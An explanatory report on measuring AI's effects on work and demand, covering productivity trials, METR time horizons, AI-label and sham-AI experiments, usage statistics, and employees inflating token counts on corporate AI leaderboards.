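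AI can make work faster but worse. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 office workers at a multinational industrial company did three kinds of task with or without AI. AI made all three faster. It improved quality when people had to create something new or present what they already knew, mostly for the weaker performers. When people had to find out something they didn't know, quality fell and varied more from person to person. A worker could easily see that the research took less time but would have to know the right answer to notice that it was worse.

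In the experiments in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 2,234 people made 11,024 advertisements, working with either another person or an AI agent. People paired with AI produced 50 percent more ads per worker. Because a human pair has two workers, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people. The comparison is with human pairs, so it does not show how much an agent adds for someone who would otherwise work alone.

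Human–AI teams wrote better text, while human pairs produced better images. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Ads with better text got more clicks per view, and ads with better images cost less per click. The human–AI teams' ads were also more alike, which could matter to an advertiser who wants to stand out. Human–AI teams that stuck to the task produced more and better ads with no loss of variety, while those that chatted with the agent as they would with a colleague tended to produce fewer and worse ones. Between two humans, such conversation raised output.

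In all these trials the participants know whether they have the AI, so part of a measured effect may come from their expectations.

### Trials with agents in 2026

Most of these experiments tested assistants that suggest text or code for a person to accept. Agents that carry out a whole job arrived later, and few trials have tested them so far. Anthropic describes one of the largest in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, randomly gave 400 of them access to its agent Claude Code for two months, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14 percent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

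An agent speeds up the start of a research project most, because it can load a dataset and run a first analysis in minutes. Six months is a short time in social science, so the extra projects may still turn into papers, but the researchers may also abandon them. Anthropic's result is also an average over everyone who received access, including people who hardly used it. In the group with access, 42 percent used AI for analysis, compared with 35 percent in the control group. The differences were 9 percentage points for cleaning data and 11 for checking results. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering an agent, which is what an employer buying licences wants to know. The effect of using one could be considerably larger.

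Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than people who had not, and an automated grader rated it higher. But more productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, and the randomized comparison, which removes this selection effect, showed more projects but no more papers. Early adopters have also had longer to learn the tools, which may explain some of the difference. The study is more credible because Anthropic published an unflattering result about a product it sells.

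METR has meanwhile looked for a design that people will not refuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), every participant had AI and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). Nobody has to work without AI, and nobody can withhold a task because METR sets it. However, the trial can only compare one model with another. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, Fable 5's advantage over working by hand is larger than 1.8 times, but the pilot cannot show by how much. It also tested a single, clearly scored programming task, which suits AI well.

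Even a large gain in a programmer's productivity may lead to a smaller gain in the software that reaches customers. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding agents raised coding productivity but raised software output by less, because colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for changes more often.

### What models can do alone

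Besides people working with AI, METR tests models on their own. The result is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t hours is

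p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b says how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Even 12 hours is far above the one-hour horizon of March 2025,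 which is reason enough not to apply METR's first trial to current tools.

An agent's time horizon does not directly measure how much time it saves, because someone has to check whether it succeeded. Suppose a job takes an expert 27 hours and an agent completes it half the time. The expert spends an hour writing instructions and three hours checking the result, then does the job by hand if the agent has failed. On average this takes 1 + 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 17.5 hours, a saving of 35 percent. If the result is hard to judge and checking takes 15 hours, the average is 29.5 hours, which is longer than doing the job without the agent.

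Checkable tasks are therefore the best case for AI, and AI is also improving most clearly on them. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The designs are improving, though. A year earlier they were clearly below METR's standard, and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now borderline above it.

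In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A draft below that standard can still save an employee time, so the test is a poor guide to how much Epoch's staff gain from AI. It does suggest that staff still need to check the models' work.

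### When people overestimate and when they gain

People overestimate AI's benefit most clearly on work they could do quickly themselves, because the task is tiny or they know it very well. Writing the request and reading the answer then take about as long as doing the task. Real gains are most common when the work is long, new to the person doing it and easy to check. These cases can overlap, as when an expert has a long but easily checked task, and METR's second trial probably lost many such tasks.

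Users can also overestimate a gain that is real. Yu and colleagues found the speedup illusion on both easy and difficult tasks, even though AI did make the difficult ones faster. Overestimation therefore does not show that a tool is useless, and users' estimates may be wrong even when it helps. If a team reports saving a third of its time and the true figure is a tenth, the software may still be worth its price, but a manager who cuts a third of the team will have cut too many people.

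Users sometimes underestimate what AI has done for them, as participants in an experiment with Copilot did. The evidence of overestimation comes mainly from settings where the measured gain was small or negative. Users of the latest agents may not misjudge them by as much as the developers METR studied in 2025 misjudged theirs, and people who have not used AI since then may well underestimate it.

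Practice alone seems unlikely to correct users' misjudgments of how much time AI saves, because people who do each task only once never see how long it would have taken the other way. An employer can provide that comparison. For example, an insurance office with 400 claims letters to write next month could toss a coin as each one arrives to decide whether staff may use AI on it, then record the time taken and any errors that customers or colleagues find later. Because the office assigns every letter, staff cannot keep the ones that suit AI out of the experiment. If the times typically vary by about half the average, the measured saving would be accurate to within roughly 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 20 percent saving from none but not to detect a 5 percent saving.

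## Experiments on labels, expectations and information

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief in AI by changing only what they tell people about a product. In some experiments people say whether they would buy the product, and in others they use it and report how well it worked.

### "Artificial intelligence" as a selling point

Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published six experiments in June 2024 on how the words "artificial intelligence" in a description affect willingness to buy. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* describes one in which two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that one version included the term. People who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The research included more than 1,000 American adults and found the same result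 in all eight categories of product and service. Cicek attributes the result to lower *emotional trust*, roughly how comfortable people feel about relying on a product. The effect was larger for purchases that people worry about, such as medical devices and financial services.

Rogelberg's *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?* (2024) describes a comparison between the labels "AI-powered" and "high tech". It shows only that AI sells less well than another flattering term, which is of little use to a manufacturer who would otherwise use neither. Gursoy told Rogelberg that many shoppers see no reason for AI in a coffee maker, and that some feel threatened by a machine more intelligent than people. A better explanation of the product might persuade the first group but probably not the second.

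The negative effect is small on average and varies widely between experiments. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people and finds an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. At that size, about 58 percent of people who judge a product or service without AI rate it above the AI version's average. The true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −1.20 and +0.78. If the effects follow a bell curve, consumers prefer the AI version in about a third of cases. People react worst to robots and better to AI assistants or plain algorithms.

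Resistance has also weakened over time, especially in people's judgments of what AI can do. This does not show that the television result has weakened, because the mix of products and questions changed over those two decades. Repeating the 2024 experiments word for word with new participants would test this directly.

Later results depend heavily on what the label describes. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (Cheng and Nam, 2026) found that people felt uneasy when a label identified the model in a product photograph as AI-generated, and saw more risk in the product. The effect disappeared for functional products and grew for symbolic ones, which people buy partly to express who they are. Gursoy's later research on hospitality, which Hollenbeck describes in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, similarly found that AI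 lowered trust more in personal services such as dining recommendations than in functional ones such as check-in.

AI can also attract buyers. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people read about a company that used either an AI or a human to keep its conduct within moral rules. For products that raise few moral concerns, average purchase intention was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human; for products that raise more, it was 4.86 and 4.48. Consumers may trust a machine more than an employee to apply a rule without favouritism. However, this experiment compared AI with a person, while the television experiment compared mentioning AI with not mentioning it.

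Consumers can judge a company more harshly for hiding its use of AI than for advertising it. *AI-washing* (2025) tested how consumers respond when they know both what a company says about its use of AI and what it does. Companies that used AI and denied it scored about 0.8 to 1 standard deviation lower on consumers' attitudes and purchase intentions than companies that truthfully said they used none. Real buyers usually learn of such a lie late or never, so the effect in the market is probably smaller.

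### Sham AI

In placebo experiments, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told online participants that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and choose word puzzles to suit them, but the difficulty never adapted. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues used a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace of a task in which people identified letters that flashed on a screen. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and said that AI was correcting its movements.

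| Experiment | People analysed | Expected performance | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 24.4 of 40 puzzles solved with the AI, 21.1 without | 24.5 with, 24.3 without |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 (58 for actual performance) | 142 of 200 answers right with the AI, 130 without (average of estimates before and after the task) | 90.1% right with, 89.4% without |
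| Von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.6 on a seven-point scale with either of two sham AIs, 3.6 without | 5.57 and 5.60 bits a second with the two sham AIs, 5.54 without |

Expectations rose in all three experiments, but performance hardly changed. People solving word puzzles predicted their score with the sham AI almost exactly but underestimated their score without it by about three puzzles. The sham AI thus mainly led them to underrate what they could do alone, whereas the error in Yu and colleagues' speedup illusion came mostly from misjudging the time taken with AI. After finishing the task, people still rated their performance as higher with the AI. Those who expected the largest benefit tended to do relatively better with the sham AI, but this correlation does not show that the expectation caused the improvement.

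In the letter task, people responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI and 611 without it, a gain of about 1 percent, and were slightly more accurate. Practice had a larger effect, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, and the gain did not depend on whether they believed in it, which makes it less likely that belief caused the gain.

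Kloft and colleagues also told about half the participants that the AI had worsened earlier users' performance, raised their stress and was unreliable. These participants still expected to do better with it. An online follow-up with 90 people tested whether this was because they hadn't taken in the warning. Everyone read the negative description, but one group could continue only after answering questions about it correctly. That group expected fewer than three extra correct answers out of 200 with the AI, which was indistinguishable from zero, while the other group expected about 20. The people who had understood the warning still expected to be somewhat faster and to do better overall. A warning can therefore lower people's expectations of AI if they read it properly, but it doesn't remove those expectations.

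The mouse experiment used a stricter measure of performance. *Fitts' law* states that the time needed to hit a target rises with the difficulty of the movement, which is

ID = log₂(2D ÷ W)

where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 1 centimetre wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and halving its width adds one bit. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a speed in bits per second, so at 5.5 bits a second this movement takes about 0.9 seconds. Von Felten and colleagues adjusted the width for how widely people's clicks actually scattered, so that careless speed would not count as skill.

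Each student made 675 clicks. Neither of the two sham AIs significantly changed their speed, errors, reported effort or usability ratings for the mouse, but in interviews students called the supposedly AI-controlled mouse smoother and faster, and one said it needed smaller hand movements. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

These results make it unlikely that belief alone explains the large gains in trials of real AI tools. For example, a placebo gain of about 1 percent is far below the 15 percent rise in problems solved by customer-support workers. However, the placebo tasks were short and simple, and belief could matter more over months of work if it makes people more willing to persist with a difficult tool.

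### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target for new AI products, all 36 chose people with more knowledge.

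The studies measured knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests instead of asking people how much they knew. One test had 25 questions on where AI is used, how it works and what rules apply to it. Another had 17 questions drafted by the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took the longer test and then rated how much they would rely on a free chatbot for four writing assignments, from not using it at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with ten more correct answers would be expected to give a rating about half a point lower.

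The link is modest. In four of the studies, the test score accounts for between 0.5 and 10 percent of the differences in people's receptivity, as calculated from the published statistics.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who sees a chatbot judge whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows about training data sees pattern-matching. People with lower scores were more receptive even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

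The studies measured knowledge but did not change it, so they do not show that teaching people about AI would put them off. Inattention could also explain part of the link. People who click at random will do badly on a test and may also pick higher numbers on a scale where careful respondents mostly choose low ones. In the student study, 42 percent failed an attention check. The result held when Tully and colleagues excluded them, but a single check will not catch every inattentive student.

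The finding gives sellers a reason to make their products seem mysterious. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) cautions that stressing AI's "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

### What information does to managers

Managers often decide whether a team uses a tool that senior executives have bought. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) report a pre-registered experiment, for which they published their planned analysis in advance, with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. They randomly assigned each manager to watch a two-minute video presenting evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

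The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The job-loss video lowered managers' willingness to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. It also lowered their hiring intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so the managers did not plan to replace staff with AI.

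The productivity video probably came too late to change most of these managers' views, since more than 70 percent already felt positive about AI and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. Among managers whose teams used AI little, the video did raise willingness to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Managers with more AI training were keener to adopt AI, unlike the more knowledgeable people in Tully and colleagues' studies. But training was not randomized either, and managers who like AI may seek it out.

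In the sham AI experiment, telling people that a system performed badly barely lowered their expectations, whereas telling managers that AI eliminates jobs changed their plans. Opinions about AI's usefulness may be harder to change than opinions about whether using it is a good idea. A vendor that advertises AI as a way to cut staff could therefore put off the managers it needs.

### Avoiding the label but believing in the tool

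An AI label can reduce demand for a product even though belief in AI makes the same product seem more helpful. Shoppers have to decide whether to trust the product and pay for it, while participants in a placebo experiment have already agreed to use the system, pay nothing and only say how well the work will go. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a system more competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", but in some uses the AI label also made them trust it less and see it as less fair.

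A pharmacy customer might avoid a blood-pressure monitor advertised as AI-powered because of privacy worries, while a nurse whose clinic supplies the same monitor might credit the AI with faster readings. If the label drives away people who distrust AI, the remaining buyers will be those most inclined to believe it helped, and their reviews may make the product look better than it performs. Testing this would require an experiment that follows the same people from the shop through months of use.

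### From stated intentions to real purchases

Participants in the television experiment stated their intentions but did not have to buy a television. Stated intentions can show which of two descriptions people prefer, but they are a poor guide to how many sales a company will gain or lose. *Not all AI is created equal* found less resistance to AI in experiments with more realistic methods. Yu and colleagues' chatbot experiments showed that intentions can also understate actual use.

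The clearest evidence on purchases comes from a randomized experiment on an Asian car-sales website. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues varied the summaries of customer reviews that 152,634 users saw between November 2024 and August 2025. When the summaries listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the label "AI-Generated" raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51 to 2.97 percent. But there were only 38 purchases with the label, compared with 70 without it, in groups of about 22,000 users each. When the summaries listed only strengths, there were 87 purchases with the label and 85 without it.

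Choi and colleagues think shoppers trusted the AI to have read all the reviews, so they found the strengths worth investigating but the weaknesses harder to ignore when spending about $62,000. The label described the summary, not the car, so the experiment does not show how an "AI-powered" car would sell. It shows that a label can increase interest while reducing sales, which a survey of interest alone would miss.

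Other measures of behaviour also give mixed results. Disclosing the use of AI in advertisements lowered the share of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points in an analysis of eight studies, including data from Meta, according to the trade publication MediaCat UK. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Using an AI image, labelled or not, made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter, and many people could not remember afterwards where the picture had come from.

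## Usage records: separating voluntary use from use that is pushed, paid for or faked

Usage records avoid a weakness of surveys and many experiments because they log what people did with a product, not what they said they would do. But they do not record why someone opened it. A nurse who finds a chatbot helpful and an engineer who wants to look busy can produce identical records. *Promotion-driven use* is use that would not occur without an offer, default setting, target, payment or advertising campaign. Most published counts mix it with use that people chose for themselves.

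### What the common counts leave out

An invented company that sells a note-taking assistant could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same month:

| Count | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,000,000 | How many people came back after signing up |
| Weekly users | 500,000 | How much each person did, since one request is enough |
| Paid seats | 30,000 | How many employees used their seat (12,000 did) |
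| Tokens | 400 billion | Whether anyone needed the text |
| Annualized revenue | $7.2 million | Whether customers will pay for a whole year |

A weekly user count can include people who rarely use the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, so a single question is enough. The January figure covers only the last week of December, when many offices and schools are closed.

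A *seat* is a licence that an employer buys for one employee. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The office software itself had more than 450 million seats, so about 3 percent of those office workers had the assistant. It is unknown how many of them used it.

Token counts depend heavily on the task. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Measured in tokens, someone who builds apps would therefore look at least 15 times as active as someone who asks for the same number of explanations. Tasks from higher-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, but the link is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations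 about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Counting messages can instead understate use. People who write a blog post in Claude's ordinary chat typically go back and forth 13 times, while those who write one with Claude Code typically send a single prompt. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code may hand over more work and still look less active.

*Annualized revenue*, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The note-taking company charges $20 a month per seat and earns $600,000 a month, so it can announce a run rate of $7.2 million even if half its customers leave in the spring. Run rate is still better evidence of demand than a count of free users, because somebody has paid. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic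 at more than $70 billion in May 2026 and called it real economic activity. That total also includes whatever customers paid for requests that served no purpose.

### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

OpenAI regularly publishes statistics from its logs. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, draws on a sample of messages that people sent between July 2024 and September 2026. Work has fallen from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of requests in these data, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Requests for practical advice now make up the largest share, at 28.1 percent, while writing has dropped from 34 to 21.4 percent and coding help to 4.6 percent, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

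The number of work requests to ChatGPT has almost certainly risen, even though their share of all requests fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. Work requests have increased if the total has grown by more than 60 percent (51.6 ÷ 32.2 = 1.6), and ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to more than a billion active users by the summer of 2026. The data cover only the free plan and the plans that individuals buy. They leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who switches to Codex no longer appears in the coding figures. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample probably underrepresents business and technical use.

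People were also more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as elsewhere, where they mostly asked for information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The more detailed October release, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), sorts requests into 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, from preparing teaching materials to analyzing business data.

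OpenAI's June study found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This suggests that people find more uses for the product over time, but an average can rise while most people lose interest. If ten people each send 20 messages in their first month, and seven of them then stop while the other three send 100 each, the total still rises by 50 percent, from 200 to 300. The study leaves out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it cannot show what share of people who sign up ever use the product. ChatGPT also improved during this period, which may explain some of the increase.

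Anthropic last updated its Economic Index, the equivalent study of Claude, in June 2026. Automated software classified each conversation by its main result. Explanations were the most common at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, much more than in ChatGPT's figures, although OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. Personal matters accounted for about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends.

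The timing of requests offers some evidence that much of this use is voluntary. People ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as at an average hour, and for sleep advice mostly in the hours before dawn. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Employers don't set targets for recipe requests, and there would be little reason to program bots to ask about tax more often just before the deadline. These people evidently wanted help, though the timing doesn't show whether they got good answers.

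Usage patterns in logs can also change because the mix of users changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of Claude conversations and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Anthropic (2026) attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays and says that new sign-ups brought more casual users. Newcomers alone could produce such a rise in personal use. If existing users hold 100 conversations, 35 of them personal, and newcomers add 30, of which 65 percent are personal, the overall share rises to 42 percent even though existing users haven't changed their habits.

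The companies that hold the logs also choose what to publish from them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI laboratories' analyses often answer their own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's usage, though its staff still collected the data. Even a perfect log would end with the model's reply, so a report that a manager sends to the board would look the same in it as one she deletes unread.

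### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026 several large technology companies found that employees were raising their usage figures by *tokenmaxxing*, which means using as many tokens as possible to look productive or committed to AI. The technology news site The Information first reported the best-known case, involving an internal ranking at Meta, on April 6.

A Meta employee had built the ranking, called "Claudeonomics" after Claude, from company data on more than 85,000 colleagues. It listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user used 281 billion. That is more than 100,000 tokens a second around the clock for 30 days, which one person could reach only by running many agents at once.

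Estimates of the cost vary widely. Munis estimates that the top user alone cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. At the same price, all 60.2 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the total at $900 million at list prices, which implies $15 per million, but thinks discounts could bring it closer to $100 million. Agents also reread the same text many times, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that its servers have stored, so the token count is a poor guide to Meta's bill.

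Meta's staff had reasons to care about the ranking. The company had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it introduced bonuses of 200 percent or more for the highest performers. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. He urged people to keep going with "no limit". Other executives also encouraged heavy token use. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

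The evidence of waste at Meta comes from a few engineers Gergely does not name. They said that many colleagues ran agents that achieved little or nothing, that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code had contributed to some outages. One guessed that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its own coding model. Their accounts make it likely that some of the 60 trillion tokens were wasted, but they don't show what share.

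The ranking disappeared two days after the first report. According to a notice on it, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked, but Gergely writes that Meta shut it down after criticism on social media.

Engineers at two other companies gave Gergely similar accounts, also anonymously. One at Microsoft, a recent recruit worried about job security, described three ways of inflating the numbers:

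- asking an AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long
- having it build prototypes of features that the engineer never meant to develop, then throwing them away
- giving the agent jobs that would have been much quicker by hand, and watching it fail

One engineer wanted only to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, and had no interest in topping the company's ranking. An engineer at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, said the company showed staff a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Developers could look up what any colleague spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising.

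Amazon set an official target of having more than 80 percent of its developers use AI every week, and in early 2026 it began tracking token use on internal rankings. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to automate needless tasks and raise their token counts. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes one unnamed employee from the newspaper's report as saying there was "just so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon told employees that the numbers would not count in performance reviews, but another employee said managers were looking at them.

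About two weeks later Amazon closed KiroRank, a ranking that scored activity on its platform for developers. Amazon said when it announced the closure that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected it was closed because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, one of them after managers had complained that they did not use AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* also reports that this employee, who was not named, called the cheating the most fun they had had at work. An Amazon spokesperson said that employees had created KiroRank as a beta project, and denied that its purpose was to encourage use for its own sake.

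Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments" instead of raw tokens, which The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. This is a better measure if Amazon can judge usefulness, but staff may learn to game it too. The weekly target of 80 percent is the easiest to meet, since a developer who asks one pointless question every Monday counts towards it.

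In June, Meta changed course and told about 6,000 employees in a memo that its internal use of AI was on track to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that it would set budgets and limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), which credits The Information. The budgets start in 2027. Meta also wants staff to use its own coding assistant more and Claude less. Bosworth now wrote that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* quotes this memo and gives the ranking's total as 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days. This differs from the total in the first reports, probably because it covers a different period.

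The underlying problem is *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before anyone ranked employees by tokens, a high count probably identified people who were experimenting seriously. Software companies made the same mistake earlier with lines of code, which programmers can add without improving a program.

Encouraging use can still be sensible. Luria thinks AI tools are very powerful but most people will not try something new without an incentive, and a company that wants to learn what the tools can do needs people to try them. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built a token ranking in 2025, before the others. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users about what they were building, which would have made pointless use embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage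 competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, to limit how long an out-of-control agent can run. Thawar says the people with the highest cost per token do more interesting work than those who use the most tokens.

Uber had trouble even without widespread reports of cheating. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Uber had encouraged its engineers to use AI by ranking teams by total use. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not connect the growing use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he allowed that the company might be releasing more than before. Quartz (2026) reported that Macdonald also said Uber would have to weigh the cost of tokens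 against the cost of employees. According to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, agents working on their own build about 10 percent of the code that Uber's staff commit.

Going over budget shows only that people used more than the finance department expected. Part of the surprise came from a pricing change, because Anthropic had moved business customers from a flat fee to usage-based charges. Macdonald's doubt is also only an executive's impression, and he may be missing gains that customers don't notice, such as quicker repairs. Uber could have settled the question by giving Claude Code to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their releases with those of the other teams.

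By June, David Martin of the consultancy BCG thought that tokenmaxxing had probably run its course. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*, quotes him as saying that many companies "just gave AI to everyone" and now want a business case. Tokenmaxxing also seems too small to explain the AI companies' revenue. If Meta paid $100 million a month for all its tokens, useful or not, that would be $1.2 billion a year, or less than 2 percent of the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The list-price estimate of $900 million a month would raise this to 15 percent, but Meta is unlikely to have paid it. Luria did not believe that the big technology companies supplied a disproportionate share of that revenue.

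### Bundles, default settings and free offers

Employers can order people to use AI, and sellers of consumer products can add it to something people already have. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, its household office subscriptions, and raised the US price of the Personal plan from $69.99 to $99.99 a year. Existing subscribers could keep the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had not informed roughly 2.7 million subscribers of this option and revealed it only to those who began to cancel.

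The number of subscribers to such a bundle is very weak evidence of demand for Copilot. Someone who thinks Word, Excel and online storage are worth $120 a year and Copilot is worth nothing will still pay $99.99. To learn how many people want Copilot, Microsoft would need to know how many choose the more expensive plan when they see both side by side, or how many open Copilot more than a few times.

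Default settings can produce even larger numbers. In July 2025 Google reported more than two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results, and more than 450 million for its chatbot Gemini. People have to open Gemini, but AI Overviews appear when they search for something else. Many of those two billion may well like the answers, but the count would be almost the same if they scrolled past them.

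Sign-ups for Meta's personal agent, Muse, fall somewhere between voluntary and pushed use. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Setting up an account is a deliberate step, so it is stronger evidence of interest than seeing an AI Overview. But Meta can advertise Muse to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp at almost no cost, so 10 million people could have signed up out of curiosity alone. The number who still gave Muse tasks a month later would be more informative.

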